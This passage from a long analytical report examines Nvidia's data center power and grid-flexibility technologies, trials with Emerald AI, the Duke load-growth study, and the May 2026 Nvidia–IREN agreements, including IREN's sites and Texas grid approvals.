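At 1,000 watts, the method in the illustration would give a gain of 14 percent. Meta's gain is smaller because each extra GPU also needs a share of the processors, switches and other equipment, whose power use doesn't fall. At 900 watts, the loss of speed starts to outweigh the benefit of more GPUs.

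Meta planned for 960 watts per GPU and installed about 83,000 GPUs. It then measured the racks' actual power use and found it could raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which made the GPUs 2 to 3 percent faster. Meta trusted the method enough to build a site around it, but the 9 percent figure comes from a simulation, because Meta didn't build a second site at 1,200 watts for comparison.

### How Nvidia gets to 30 and 40 percent

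Nvidia's older claim of up to 30 percent higher throughput also appears in one of its technical posts as up to 30 percent more GPUs at a 500-megawatt facility. If each GPU ran 12 percent slower, as in Meta's 900-watt case, 30 percent more GPUs would do only about 14 percent more work. Nvidia gives no test conditions for either version.

The newer figure, up to 40 percent more GPUs, is a projection for Vera Rubin. In an example from Nvidia's guide to MaxLPS, 1 megawatt supports 400 GPUs at a PUE of 1.1. If every rack were given its full 227 kilowatts, the same megawatt would support about 288, so 400 is 39 percent more. The example works only if racks average about 164 kilowatts. Nvidia says its testing of Vera Rubin is still in progress.

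MaxLPS reaches that average partly by sharing power between racks. Operators normally reserve enough power for every rack to reach its maximum at the same time, which rarely happens. Every few seconds, Nvidia's Dynamic Power Software checks how much power each rack is using and lends the unused part of its reservation to other racks. In one example from Nvidia, fixed reservations leave 170 of a site's 540 kilowatts unused, enough for another rack.

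Nvidia published some measurements in August 2026, all from inference:

| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Power reserved per rack before | 125 kW | 136 kW |
| Power reserved per rack with MaxLPS | 90 kW | 101 kW |
| Extra racks in the same power | 39% | 35% |

Nvidia says the racks did as much work as before. If that holds across a whole site, nearly all the computing from the extra racks would be a gain. But the post doesn't give the number of racks or the length of the tests, and the Vera Rubin test started from 136 kilowatts, far below the rack's 227-kilowatt maximum. An operator that already reserves power based on what its racks actually use would gain less.

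Nvidia acknowledges that training offers less room for savings because it keeps GPUs closer to their maximum. The power-sharing software is still a developer preview, and Nvidia has not published a before-and-after comparison of a full site's output.

IREN may find MaxLPS harder to use than Meta would, because Meta runs its own jobs. A customer who rents whole machines from IREN pays for their full speed, so IREN would probably have to agree with the customer on a lower power limit or charge less per GPU.

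### Phaidra's 10 percent

Phaidra sells software that controls data center cooling. In March 2026, Nvidia said Phaidra had combined Max-Q with its AI agent to deliver "about 10% more compute". The extra computing would come from using less power for cooling.

Ordinary cooling controls react after the coolant has warmed up, which Phaidra (2026) says can take three to five minutes, so operators keep the coolant colder than necessary in case many GPUs start work at once. Phaidra's agent instead monitors the racks' power use and adjusts the cooling within 10 seconds of a jump. If temperatures stay steadier, the operator can run warmer coolant, use its chillers less and use the saved power for GPUs.

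Phaidra compared its agent with well-tuned ordinary controls on working Nvidia machines, including some at CoreWeave. The agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent. This result measures temperature, not computing, and Phaidra describes moving power from cooling to GPUs as the project's next phase, so the 10 percent figure looks like an estimate.

It would also be hard to achieve at an efficient site. At a PUE of 1.2, the average IREN expects at Childress, computers already receive 83 percent of the electricity. Giving them 10 percent more would require lowering the PUE to 1.09, which means halving the power used for cooling and other overhead.

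### From a grid signal to a slower job

Flex deals with the few hours a year when a grid is short of power. Nvidia's design works with partners such as Emerald AI, a company whose Conductor software adjusts AI jobs to suit the grid. A request passes through five steps:

1. A utility or grid operator asks for a cut, usually through a partner. The request gives the size of the cut, its start and duration, and how gradually the site should reduce and restore its demand.
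2. Flex turns the request into a power target for the site and publishes it on DSX Exchange.
3. Dynamic Power Software divides the target among the GPUs and sets a power limit for each one.
4. If lower limits aren't enough, the software that schedules jobs can pause some, give them fewer GPUs or send work to another site. Nvidia's power software doesn't do this itself.
5. Flex reports the response to the partner, and the site's meters show whether it kept its commitment.

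Lowering a power limit takes effect almost immediately. Pausing a training job or running it on fewer GPUs saves more power, but the job has to save a checkpoint first.

The jobs that can be delayed are mostly those with no one waiting for an answer, including training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) and batch inference, such as summarizing an archive overnight. A chatbot can't pause, but another site may be able to answer its users.

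Emerald AI's researchers sort jobs into four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier can't slow down. Jobs in the other three may lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average speed over three to six hours.

This works best when a site runs many jobs of different priority. If one training job fills a building, there are no lower-priority jobs to pause. In that case, Meta's engineers recommend reducing power evenly across the job's GPUs, so that no single GPU slows the rest.

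### What the trials measured

| Trial | Size | Cut | Duration | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 GPUs, about 100 kW | 25% | 3 hours | Every job stayed within its tier's limit |
| London | 96 GPUs, 130 kW | 10 to 40% | 2 to 10 hours | Top-priority jobs kept nearly full speed |
| Ashburn, Virginia, to Chicago | 80 GPUs and 60 kW at each site | GPUs limited to 375 W | 3 hours | Answers at Ashburn started about 30 milliseconds later |
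| Silicon Valley Power pilot | Several megawatts | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nscale, reported December 2026 | Not reported | 25% of GPU power | Not reported | Not reported |

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that Emerald AI ran with Nvidia and the utility Salt River Project on a computing cluster in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. On 1 and 3 May 2025, the cluster cut its power by 25 percent during peak demand on two local grids. It reduced its power over 15 minutes, held the cut for three hours, and didn't exceed its earlier level afterwards. The team also replayed a 2020 grid emergency in California, with a 15 percent cut followed by another 10 percent.

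Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its tier allowed. But those limits were generous. In one of the four job mixes, 20 of the 32 servers ran jobs that were allowed to lose half their speed. The researchers had also measured beforehand how each job responded to lower power, and they calculated the power reductions from the GPUs' readings, which leave out cooling.

The London trial was more demanding. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Conductor did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish, and that some requests came without warning. Over five days, the grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met every target. In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike, it cut its power by about 30 percent in 40 seconds. Another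 test reproduced the surge in demand when millions of British viewers switch on kettles during a break in a football match.

The same group tested moving work from Ashburn, Virginia, to Chicago during a winter peak. It limited the GPUs in Ashburn, and a program that distributes requests sent about a tenth of the traffic to Chicago. Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kilowatts, about 5 percent of that cluster's size. Williams and colleagues generated the traffic with an Nvidia testing tool, although they call it live. Moving work this way requires spare GPUs at the second site and adds to demand on that site's grid. Both clusters were in Oracle data centers, so this was not a test of Nvidia's research center in Manassas.

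Larger tests have begun. Data Center Frontier reports that Emerald AI and the utility Silicon Valley Power are running a multi-megawatt commercial pilot of DSX Flex. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that the cloud company Nscale had cut GPU power by 25 percent in response to a grid signal in early testing. The summary in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Pushes Beyond Data Centers Into Energy, Robotics, and Quantum* (2026) omits how many GPUs took part, how long the cut lasted and how much their work slowed.

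Companies that sell the technology took part in all these trials, but the results still show that GPU clusters can follow a grid operator's instructions quickly and accurately. They don't show how a site the size of IREN's 2-gigawatt Sweetwater project would behave, because it would be about 15,000 times larger than the London cluster and its pumps, chillers and batteries would also have to respond.

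### Where the 100 gigawatts comes from

In March, Nvidia and Emerald AI announced that they would work with six energy companies on flexible AI factories (Nvidia, 2026). Benzinga's *Nvidia Partners With 6 US Energy Giants To Unlock 100 Gigawatts* (2026) described the aim as tapping up to 100 gigawatts of underused grid capacity. The figure goes back to *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025).

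Utilities build enough capacity for the highest demand they expect, so much of it sits idle for most of the year. Norris and colleagues added a constant new load to each hour of past demand in 22 regions, which together serve 95 percent of US peak load. In the few hours when the total exceeded the peak that planners had prepared for, they assumed the new customers would cut back. They then calculated how much load each region could add for a given amount of cutting:

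| Share of the new load's yearly energy cut | New load, 22 regions | New load, ERCOT | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 6.5 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 10.0 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 14.7 GW | 2.5 hours |

The 100 gigawatts corresponds to the 0.5 percent case. Half a percent of a year is 44 hours, but the cuts would be spread over more hours because most would be partial. Colangelo and colleagues describe the condition as a cut of roughly 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year, which is equivalent to 50 hours at full load, or 0.57 percent of a year.

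In the Duke study, the new load keeps at least half its power in nearly 90 percent of the hours with cuts. In the remaining hours it has to cut more than half, which is deeper than any cut in the Phoenix or London trials. A data center might need batteries or generators for those hours, and the study's definition of flexibility allows both.

The study also leaves out the limits of transmission lines and the time power plants need to start up or change their output. A region could have enough generation while the line to a particular data center is already full. Norris and colleagues call their result a first estimate and warn against concluding that the US can meet its growing demand without new power plants and lines. The 10 gigawatts estimated for ERCOT would also have to cover all new customers, and Sweetwater alone would take up a fifth of it.

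### Is it worth slowing expensive GPUs?

The main objection to flexible demand is that leaving GPUs idle wastes far more money than it saves on electricity. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) puts the investment in a 1-gigawatt AI factory at $50 billion. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $1,140 an hour per megawatt, whether or not the GPUs are working.

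IREN's recent contracts bring in $20 million a year per megawatt of IT load, or about $2,300 per megawatt-hour. At an assumed typical wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for that computing, including cooling, costs about $60. Turning the GPUs off would lose almost 40 times as much revenue as it saved in electricity, so IREN's experience of switching off mining machines doesn't apply to GPUs.

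Advocates of flexibility reply that its main benefit is an earlier grid connection. A site with 100 megawatts of IT load would earn about $2 billion a year at IREN's prices. Cutting 0.5 percent of its computing would cost $10 million a year, while opening one month earlier would bring in about $167 million, enough to cover almost 17 years of cuts. Norris and colleagues cite utilities that report waits of up to 7 to 10 years, so the gain could be much more than one month's revenue.

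Partial cuts lose even less computing if the site limits GPU power instead of switching GPUs off. In Meta's simulation, reducing GPU power by 25 percent reduced speed by only 12 percent. But a site that already uses Max-Q has made the cuts that lose the least speed. Going from 1,200 to 1,000 watts saves 17 percent of the power and reduces speed by 5 percent, while saving the next 10 percent of power reduces speed by over 7 percent. An operator that uses Max-Q to fit extra GPUs on its site therefore loses more speed with each later cut.

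The reply is convincing for a developer that has everything ready except a grid connection. It is weaker where the delay comes from waiting for a transformer, since transformers took two to five years to arrive in 2024. It also matters less where IREN already has firm rights to grid power. Flex would be useful there mainly if it let IREN connect more megawatts, or if a utility paid enough for cutting demand.

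### What grid operators accept

Most planners still treat a data center as a firm load, one that must receive full power even when the grid is most strained. Some utilities and grid operators have begun to offer an alternative. In March 2022, ERCOT introduced an interim process for large customers that wanted to connect within two years. Customers able to adjust their demand on instruction could ask ERCOT to study them as flexible, which might let them connect more megawatts. Pacific Gas and Electric in California later started Flex Connect, which gives some flexible customers faster access. These arrangements can be temporary, with the customer moving to firm service once the utility finishes its upgrades.

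Federal rules are changing too. Williams and colleagues note that a December 2025 order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission led some regional grid operators to revise their terms for non-firm service, which may let data centers apply as customers whose power the operator can cut. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also directed the commission to standardize how large loads connect to the grid, though the initial notice left many questions open, according to the Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth* news page.

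Flexible service is optional in these programs, unlike ERCOT's requirement that large loads stay connected through brief faults. A site that chooses flexible service has to cut demand reliably, because planners who count on a 100-megawatt cut may not build the capacity to manage without it. Nvidia says its power software responds to power events and emergency policies only "on a best-effort basis". A utility would probably want a firmer guarantee, such as batteries that can cover the shortfall or a switch that disconnects part of the site if the software fails.

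## What did Nvidia and IREN agree to in May 2026?

On 7 May 2026, Nvidia and IREN said they intended to support up to 5 gigawatts of data centers, but they announced no obligation to build them. IREN also gave Nvidia a right to buy its shares. The same day, IREN announced a firm $3.4 billion contract with Nvidia, which uses only 60 megawatts of existing buildings at Childress. Later that month, IREN ordered $1.6 billion of equipment from Dell for that contract.

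| | Size | Timing | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gigawatt plan | Up to 5 GW | "Over time" | The companies announced no minimum for either side |
| Share right | Up to 30 million shares for $2.1 billion | Five years | IREN must sell if Nvidia meets the conditions and chooses to buy |
| Cloud contract | 60 MW, $3.4 billion | Five years, with a start planned for early 2027 | IREN must supply computing, and Nvidia must pay for it |
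| Dell order | $1.6 billion | Payment within 30 days of each shipment | Dell must supply the equipment, and IREN must pay for it |

### How firm is the 5-gigawatt plan?

In their joint announcement, Nvidia and IREN wrote that they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" of DSX-aligned infrastructure "over time". They could change that intention, and the wording sets no deadline or minimum, so 100 megawatts would be consistent with it. "Support" could mean supplying GPUs, advising engineers or finding customers, and it doesn't specify who pays for the buildings and equipment.

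Unlike IREN's agreement with Dell, which is a binding order, the 5-gigawatt statement has no buyer, seller, price or payment dates. Nvidia and IREN also announced no minimum purchase, no construction schedule and no penalty if either does less than planned, though they may have agreed on firmer terms in private.

In its part of the announcement, IREN also warns that its forward-looking statements are "neither promises nor guarantees". US-listed companies routinely include such warnings because they give some legal protection against investors' lawsuits if a forecast proves wrong. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how serious the two companies are, and the wording of the plan is better evidence.

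The plan is most specific about Sweetwater, IREN's 2-gigawatt site in Texas. The companies expect future work to focus there and the site to become a "flagship deployment" for DSX. Nvidia has some reason to help, because it would be embarrassed if its flagship failed. But Sweetwater accounts for only 40 percent of the 5 gigawatts, and the companies didn't allocate the other 3 gigawatts to specific sites.

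Nvidia and IREN also said they hope to reach AI startups, other companies built around AI, and ordinary businesses. They did not say that Nvidia would rent any of the 5 gigawatts or pay for capacity that IREN couldn't fill.

The announcement gives neither company exclusive rights. Nvidia has continued to invest in other developers. In August, it took a minority stake in Cloverleaf Infrastructure, its third investment in a land and power company in quick succession, according to *Nvidia buys into a third land and power company this month* (Dina, 2026). IREN did not announce any promise to keep competitors' chips out of its buildings, and an order it announced in September 2025 included about 1,100 GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD.

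In the headline of its 7 May results release, IREN called the arrangement a "5GW strategic partnership", without "up to", so a reader could easily mistake the maximum for an agreed amount. The highlights of its August results cover customers, loans and construction, but they include no new commitment to the plan and don't mention DSX or the partnership. That doesn't mean the companies have dropped the plan.

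### What does "DSX-aligned" require?

The companies didn't define "DSX-aligned" in the announcement or name anyone who would check whether a site qualifies. In its results release, IREN used a broader phrase, "NVIDIA-aligned infrastructure and architecture". A site could fit that description by using Nvidia's GPUs and networks, whatever the design of its power and cooling.

There are at least three reasonable ways to read the phrase:

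| Possible meaning | What a site would need | Would air-cooled buildings at Childress qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The full design | The building, power and cooling that Nvidia specifies for Vera Rubin | No |
| Compatible racks | Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks, in a building of IREN's own design | No |
| Shared software | Nvidia GPUs and some DSX programs | Possibly |

The size of the plan suggests that it covers more than new sites that follow the full DSX design. IREN's 5 gigawatts of secured power appears to include 750 megawatts at Childress and 160 megawatts in British Columbia, where many of the buildings are older than DSX. If only new sites that follow the full design counted, IREN would have about 4.1 gigawatts and would need to find more power to reach 5.

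The design will also change with each hardware generation. IREN expected most of the capacity at Sweetwater and at Kiowa, its site in Oklahoma, to start operating in 2028 or later, so those buildings may follow designs that Nvidia hadn't yet written in May 2026. The word "aligned" may be deliberately loose, because a promise to follow the Vera Rubin version could have tied IREN to an outdated design.

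In August, IREN (2026) reported that Horizon 1, the first of the four buildings for Microsoft, had achieved "NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud" status with its GB300 racks. Nvidia gives this label to cloud companies whose machines perform close to its own benchmark results. The label is useful to customers because a badly configured network can waste much of a GPU's speed. It concerns computing performance rather than the design of the building, and IREN did not connect it with DSX.

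Nvidia and IREN could make the term "DSX-aligned" testable by naming the version of the design that each site follows and listing the changes IREN has made. An outside engineer with access to Nvidia's restricted documents could then check the sites. Until the companies do something like this, a count of "DSX-aligned" megawatts will depend mostly on how they choose to use the term.

### Nvidia's right to buy shares

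The share right is much more precise than the 5-gigawatt plan. Nvidia may buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each over five years, for a total of up to $2.1 billion. IREN would issue the shares and sell them directly to Nvidia, so the money would go to IREN rather than to existing shareholders.

The right works like a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy something at a fixed price but doesn't require the purchase. If IREN's shares traded at $100, Nvidia could pay $2.1 billion for shares worth $3 billion. If they traded at $60, Nvidia would have no financial reason to pay the fixed price of $70, and IREN would receive nothing. IREN therefore can't count on the $2.1 billion when planning construction.

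IREN's results release mentions "regulatory limitations" as a condition but doesn't name the regulators. IREN is an Australian company with most of its planned capacity in the US, so competition or foreign-investment rules in either country could matter. The number of shares is also subject to adjustments, which contracts of this kind usually include for events such as a share split. In a two-for-one split, 30 million shares at $70 would become 60 million at $35, and the total price would stay the same.

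The joint announcement described the right as "issued", while a note in IREN's results release the same day said that IREN "has agreed to sell" it under a Securities Purchase Agreement. The companies had evidently signed a contract about the shares, but they announced no signed contract for the 5 gigawatts.

IREN's co-CEO has described another condition, that the right vests, or becomes usable, as IREN deploys GPUs. Nvidia could buy all 30 million shares only after IREN had deployed 600,000 GPUs. This condition is less certain than the price and the number of shares, because neither the joint announcement nor the note in IREN's results mentions GPUs.

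If vesting is proportional, every 20,000 GPUs would let Nvidia buy another million shares for $70 million. IREN's planned fleet of 150,000 GPUs would let Nvidia buy 7.5 million shares for $525 million, a quarter of the shares covered by the right. The right could instead vest in a few large steps, and Nvidia might then have to wait longer for the first shares.

The method of counting could also change the result considerably:

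- **Existing GPUs:** If IREN's 2026 fleet counts, it needs another 450,000 GPUs. If only later purchases count, it needs all 600,000.
- **Replacements:** If the contract counts every GPU that IREN ever installs, replacing old ones would add to the total without any new buildings. If it counts only GPUs in use at the same time, replacements would add nothing.
- **Chips or packages:** A Rubin GPU combines two large chips in one package. In 2025, Nvidia planned to count each chip as a GPU and called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144, before it returned to the name NVL72. Counting chips would halve the number of packages that IREN has to install.

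### How much power would 600,000 GPUs need?

Nvidia's share right could vest fully long before IREN reaches 5 gigawatts. The simplest estimate uses IREN's plan for the end of 2026, which was 150,000 GPUs in 480 megawatts of gross power:

- 480,000 kilowatts ÷ 150,000 GPUs = 3.2 kilowatts per GPU
- 600,000 GPUs × 3.2 kilowatts = 1.92 gigawatts

That is 38 percent of 5 gigawatts. The 150,000 figure dates from March 2026, when IREN (2026) ordered more than 50,000 B300 GPUs for its air-cooled buildings at Mackenzie, British Columbia, and at Childress. IREN published the 480 megawatts separately, in May, but the two figures seem to describe the same fleet. On its 2025 results call, IREN said Horizon 1 and 2 could hold over 38,000 GB300 GPUs, so all four Horizon buildings should hold about 76,000. In its May release, IREN put another 74,000 at its other buildings, which brings the total to 150,000.

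This fleet mixes Horizon's liquid-cooled racks, which need about 3.9 kilowatts of gross power per GPU, with air-cooled machines that need much less. For example, IREN expected its 50-megawatt site at Prince George to hold about 20,000 Blackwell GPUs, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. Part of the difference is probably spare capacity in Horizon's grid connection.

The next table extends the calculation to other hardware. The Vera Rubin rows use the earlier estimates of 193,000 to 303,000 GPUs per gigawatt. The last row uses Nvidia's example site, where software keeps the GPUs below full power.

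| Hardware | Gross power per GPU | Power for 600,000 GPUs | Share of 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled Blackwell, as at Prince George | 2.5 kW | 1.5 GW | 30% |
| IREN's mixed fleet for 2026 | 3.2 kW | 1.9 GW | 38% |
| GB300 racks, as at Horizon | 3.9 kW | 2.4 GW | 47% |
| Vera Rubin, high case | 3.3 kW | 2.0 GW | 40% |
| Vera Rubin, middle case | 4.4 kW | 2.6 GW | 53% |
| Vera Rubin, low case | 5.2 kW | 3.1 GW | 62% |
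| Vera Rubin, Nvidia's example site | 2.4 kW | 1.4 GW | 29% |

In the most realistic case, IREN would keep its 150,000 GPUs in 480 megawatts and add 450,000 Vera Rubin GPUs at 4.4 kilowatts each. It would then need about 2.5 gigawatts, or half of the announced maximum. If "GPU" in the contract means a chip rather than a package, 600,000 Rubin chips would need only about 1.3 gigawatts. Later GPUs could raise these figures, because each generation so far has tended to use more power per GPU.

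IREN could have a little over 300,000 GPUs by the end of 2027, about halfway to 600,000, if it meets its targets. It planned to add 730 megawatts of gross power that year, for a total of 1,210 megawatts. The estimate assumes that Vera Rubin racks fill the added space. Using some of that space for air-cooled machines would raise the number slightly.

So the share right may give Nvidia a reason to help IREN grow to 2 or 3 gigawatts, but it offers no extra reward for growth beyond that. Nvidia would still earn money on any further GPUs it sold.

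### The $3.4 billion contract at Childress

Nvidia and IREN announced a separate cloud contract on the same day as the 5-gigawatt plan. Under it, IREN will buy air-cooled Blackwell GPUs, install them in existing buildings at Childress and rent the computing to Nvidia for five years. IREN expects the service to start in early 2027.

IREN describes the Nvidia deal as a managed services contract, so IREN will probably operate much of the software as well as the machines. It agreed to buy the cloud software company Mirantis partly for this kind of work, and said in May that the purchase would support the Nvidia contract. IREN completed the purchase by August.

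The contract won't create a new DSX site, because the buildings would need a major conversion before they could hold liquid-cooled Vera Rubin racks. IREN could still run some DSX software there, and the companies might count the site toward the plan under the broadest reading of "DSX-aligned." It would contribute just over 1 percent of 5 gigawatts.

IREN hasn't published the number of GPUs, but its other projects allow an estimate. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, as at Prince George, 60 megawatts would supply about 24,000. In 2025, IREN ordered 4,200 B200 GPUs at about $46,000 each, including related equipment. At that price, the $1.6 billion Dell order would buy about 35,000. The lower estimate is more likely, because the Dell order also includes storage, integration services and warranties. Either number would be about 4 to 6 percent of the 600,000 GPUs needed for full vesting, if these GPUs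 count toward it.

Nvidia will pay an average of about $680 million a year, or $11 million per megawatt. Microsoft's contract for Horizon brings in about $1.9 billion a year, or $9.5 million per megawatt of IT load and $6.3 million per megawatt of gross power. Nvidia is therefore paying more per megawatt than Microsoft, whether IREN's figure of 60 megawatts refers to IT load or gross power. The managed services may explain part of the difference, and rental prices may have risen in the six months between the two contracts.

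In May, IREN reported $3.1 billion of annual revenue under contract, but $0.7 billion of that was from Nvidia, which would start in 2027 and wasn't part of IREN's $3.7 billion target for the end of 2026. The remaining $2.4 billion covered 65 percent of the target, compared with 84 percent if the Nvidia revenue is included. By August, IREN reported $4 billion under contract for its 2026 capacity, so its contracts seem to have covered the target by then.

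### The Dell order

IREN has to buy Nvidia's chips before it can supply Nvidia, so on 19 May an IREN subsidiary agreed to buy GPUs, servers, storage and networking equipment from Dell for about $1.6 billion. IREN reported the purchase to the US securities regulator as a "material definitive agreement", the category for binding contracts that matter to investors.

Nvidia will pay $680 million a year for five years, so IREN would need about 2.4 years of payments to cover the equipment, not counting electricity, staff and interest.

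The timing adds some risk because IREN must pay Dell within 30 days after each batch ships, but doesn't expect to have the machines ready for Nvidia until early 2027. IREN was still arranging loans for the purchase when it announced the order. For example, if a batch shipped on 1 November and started work on 1 February, IREN would have to pay Dell by 1 December. Unless Nvidia paid in advance, that would be two months before the machines earned anything.

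Delays at Childress could lengthen the gap. IREN warns investors that late delivery under its customer contracts could reduce or postpone payments, require it to compensate customers, or let them cancel. The warning covers its contracts in general, so Nvidia's rights may differ. A signed contract still makes the income much more likely than an intention does, but IREN has to deliver working machines before it can collect.

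The parent company, IREN, has also unconditionally guaranteed the subsidiary's payments, so Dell could demand payment from IREN if the subsidiary ran out of money. Dell had good reason to want this protection, since IREN's May filing refers to an earlier default on equipment loans.

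## How much of the 5 gigawatts has been built, and what could stop the rest?

In autumn 2026, IREN was probably renting out AI computing from a little over 100 megawatts, about 2 percent of the 5 gigawatts. It plans to reach 1,210 megawatts by the end of 2027 and to build the remaining three quarters from 2028. More than half of the 5 gigawatts would be in Texas, where the state has paused grid approvals for large data centers and the next governor has promised a moratorium. IREN also has to raise the money and build much faster than it has so far.

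### IREN's sites

| Site | Capacity | Grid status | Construction | Cooling | Customer | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetwater 1, Texas | 1,400 MW | Substation live, ERCOT status conditional | 300 MW under way | Not known | None known | 300 MW in late 2027, more from 2028 |
| Sweetwater 2, Texas | 600 MW | ERCOT status conditional | None known | Not known | None known | 2028 or later |
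| Kiowa, Oklahoma | 1,600 MW | Secured, according to IREN | None known | Not known | None known | From 2028 |
| Childress, Texas | 750 MW | Live | Horizon 1 delivered, other buildings under way | Liquid in Horizon, air in older buildings | Microsoft, Nvidia | 2026 and 2027 |
| Spain | 490 MW | Secured, according to IREN | None known | Not known | None known | 2028 or later |
| British Columbia, three sites | 160 MW | Live | Converting from bitcoin mining | Mostly air | Various AI companies | 2026 |
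| **Total in May 2026** | **5,000 MW** | | | | | |
| Australia, announced later | 800 MW | Not known | None known | Not known | None known | Not known |

The sites on the May list add up to exactly 5,000 megawatts, so the 5-gigawatt maximum in the Nvidia announcement is almost certainly the size of IREN's whole portfolio at the time. The Australian site brings the total to 5,800 megawatts.

The May total also included 490 megawatts in Spain that IREN didn't yet own. They came with Nostrum Group, a developer that IREN hadn't finished buying. Without Spain, the total was 4,510 megawatts.

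In a statement on 8 September, IREN (2026) said it adds a project to its announced portfolio only after signing a grid connection agreement. That is a stricter test than some developers use, but a signed agreement doesn't guarantee the power. IREN warned in its May filing that the power at its secured sites could be "materially less than initially expected", arrive late, or come with technical conditions.

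### From secured power to running computers

| Stage | Capacity | Share of 5,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Secured, according to IREN | 5,000 MW | 100% |
| At sites with a live grid connection | 2,310 MW | 46% |
| Running or due by the end of 2027 | 1,210 MW | 24% |
| Earning AI revenue in autumn 2026 (estimate) | 100 to 125 MW | 2 to 3% |
| Running and described by IREN as DSX-aligned | None known | 0% |

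The second row includes Sweetwater 1, Childress and British Columbia at their full size. Sweetwater 1 had a live 1,400-megawatt power connection but no working data center, so a connected site may still need a lot of work before it can run GPUs.

IREN's 2027 target matches the combined total of 1,210 megawatts from all of British Columbia (160 megawatts) and Childress (750), plus the 300 megawatts under construction at Sweetwater 1. IREN therefore seems to plan to fill its two former mining regions and open the first part of Sweetwater. The remaining 3,790 megawatts are at Kiowa, Spain and the rest of Sweetwater.

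IREN plans to add 730 megawatts in 2027. If it kept up that pace, it would finish the other 3,790 megawatts in early 2033. The Australian site would take another year. IREN may speed up as it gains experience, but it has never added 730 megawatts of AI capacity in a year.

The estimate of running capacity is based on revenue. In May, IREN expected 480 megawatts to bring in $3.7 billion a year, or about $7.7 million per megawatt. Its AI revenue was $200 million in the quarter to September, or $800 million a year, which corresponds to 104 megawatts at that rate. This is consistent with the 125 megawatts of gross power at Horizon 1 and Prince George combined. The estimate is rough because prices vary between contracts, new GPUs may have run for only part of the quarter, and some of the revenue may have come from Mirantis's software.

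How much of this is DSX-aligned depends on what the phrase means. IREN doesn't describe any working site that way in its May results. If it means the full Vera Rubin design, none of it counts, because IREN designed Horizon 1 for an earlier generation of racks, before Nvidia introduced the name DSX. If liquid-cooled Nvidia racks are enough, Horizon 1 adds 75 megawatts now, and the other three Horizon buildings for Microsoft would bring the total to 300 megawatts. Air-cooled conversions could count only if running some DSX software is enough.

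If only new sites counted, the Australian one would raise IREN's total from about 4.1 gigawatts to 4.9, close to the announced maximum.

### What IREN is building at Sweetwater

Nvidia and IREN chose Sweetwater as their flagship site. It consists of a 1,700-acre parcel for Sweetwater 1 and a 500-acre parcel for Sweetwater 2, according to w.media's *IREN granted conditional Base Load status for 2 GW Texas campus* (2026).

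In spring 2026, IREN energized the 1,400-megawatt substation at Sweetwater 1, connecting it to live high-voltage power. IREN said the work was finished on schedule. This mattered because a data center can't draw power from a transmission line without large transformers, which can take years to arrive.

The first buildings will be much smaller than the substation. IREN is constructing 300 megawatts of gross capacity and aims to deliver it in the fourth quarter of 2027. That is:

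- 21 percent of Sweetwater 1
- 15 percent of the 2-gigawatt campus
- 6 percent of the 5 gigawatts

It is slightly larger than Nvidia's 263-megawatt example building. With Vera Rubin racks and the middle estimate of 228,000 GPUs per gigawatt, it would hold about 68,000 GPUs. The substation's other 1,100 megawatts would still have no data center to supply.

### How ERCOT decides which projects can connect

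A utility's finding that a new data center fits on its network can be wrong if several others apply to connect nearby. For example, if a line has 1,000 megawatts to spare and two developers each want 600, each project passes when engineers study it alone, but the line can't supply both.

ERCOT's answer is Batch Zero, a one-time study of many large requests together. It covers projects of 75 megawatts or more that meet certain conditions, and the state's Public Utility Commission approved it in June 2026. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), an explainer from a law firm, describes three possible results for a project:

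- **Base Load:** engineers have already studied the project enough for it to connect.
- **Studied Load:** the project needs further study in Batch Zero, which will determine how much power it can have and when.
- **Not included:** the project has to wait for a later study.

Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) reports that ERCOT sent out conditional classifications on 3 September. Five days later, IREN announced that both Sweetwater sites had received Base Load status, the best of the three classifications. The company said some of its unannounced projects were also in Batch Zero.

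The conditional status is good news for IREN, but several competitors have it too. According to w.media, the developer Galaxy Digital announced conditional places for 4.2 gigawatts, Hut 8 for 1 gigawatt and CleanSpark for 585 megawatts. ERCOT still has to check that each project meets the conditions, and it will remove any that fail or don't reply.

In a presentation to the commission on 20 August, ERCOT (2026) lists the evidence it may request. Depending on how a project qualified, this includes purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, binding contracts with builders, proof of control over the land, and financial security. ERCOT can also inspect sites that want to start drawing power before April 2027. A developer has to show who will use the electricity. This may be easier for IREN than for a landlord, because IREN owns its computers and could probably qualify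 as the user without first signing a tenant.

Each developer must also supply a technical model of how its site will behave on the grid. ERCOT has good reason to want one, because power demand at training sites can swing sharply. By August it had reviewed 290 models and found only about 18 percent acceptable the first time. Developers get 24 days to correct a faulty model before ERCOT drops the project from the study.

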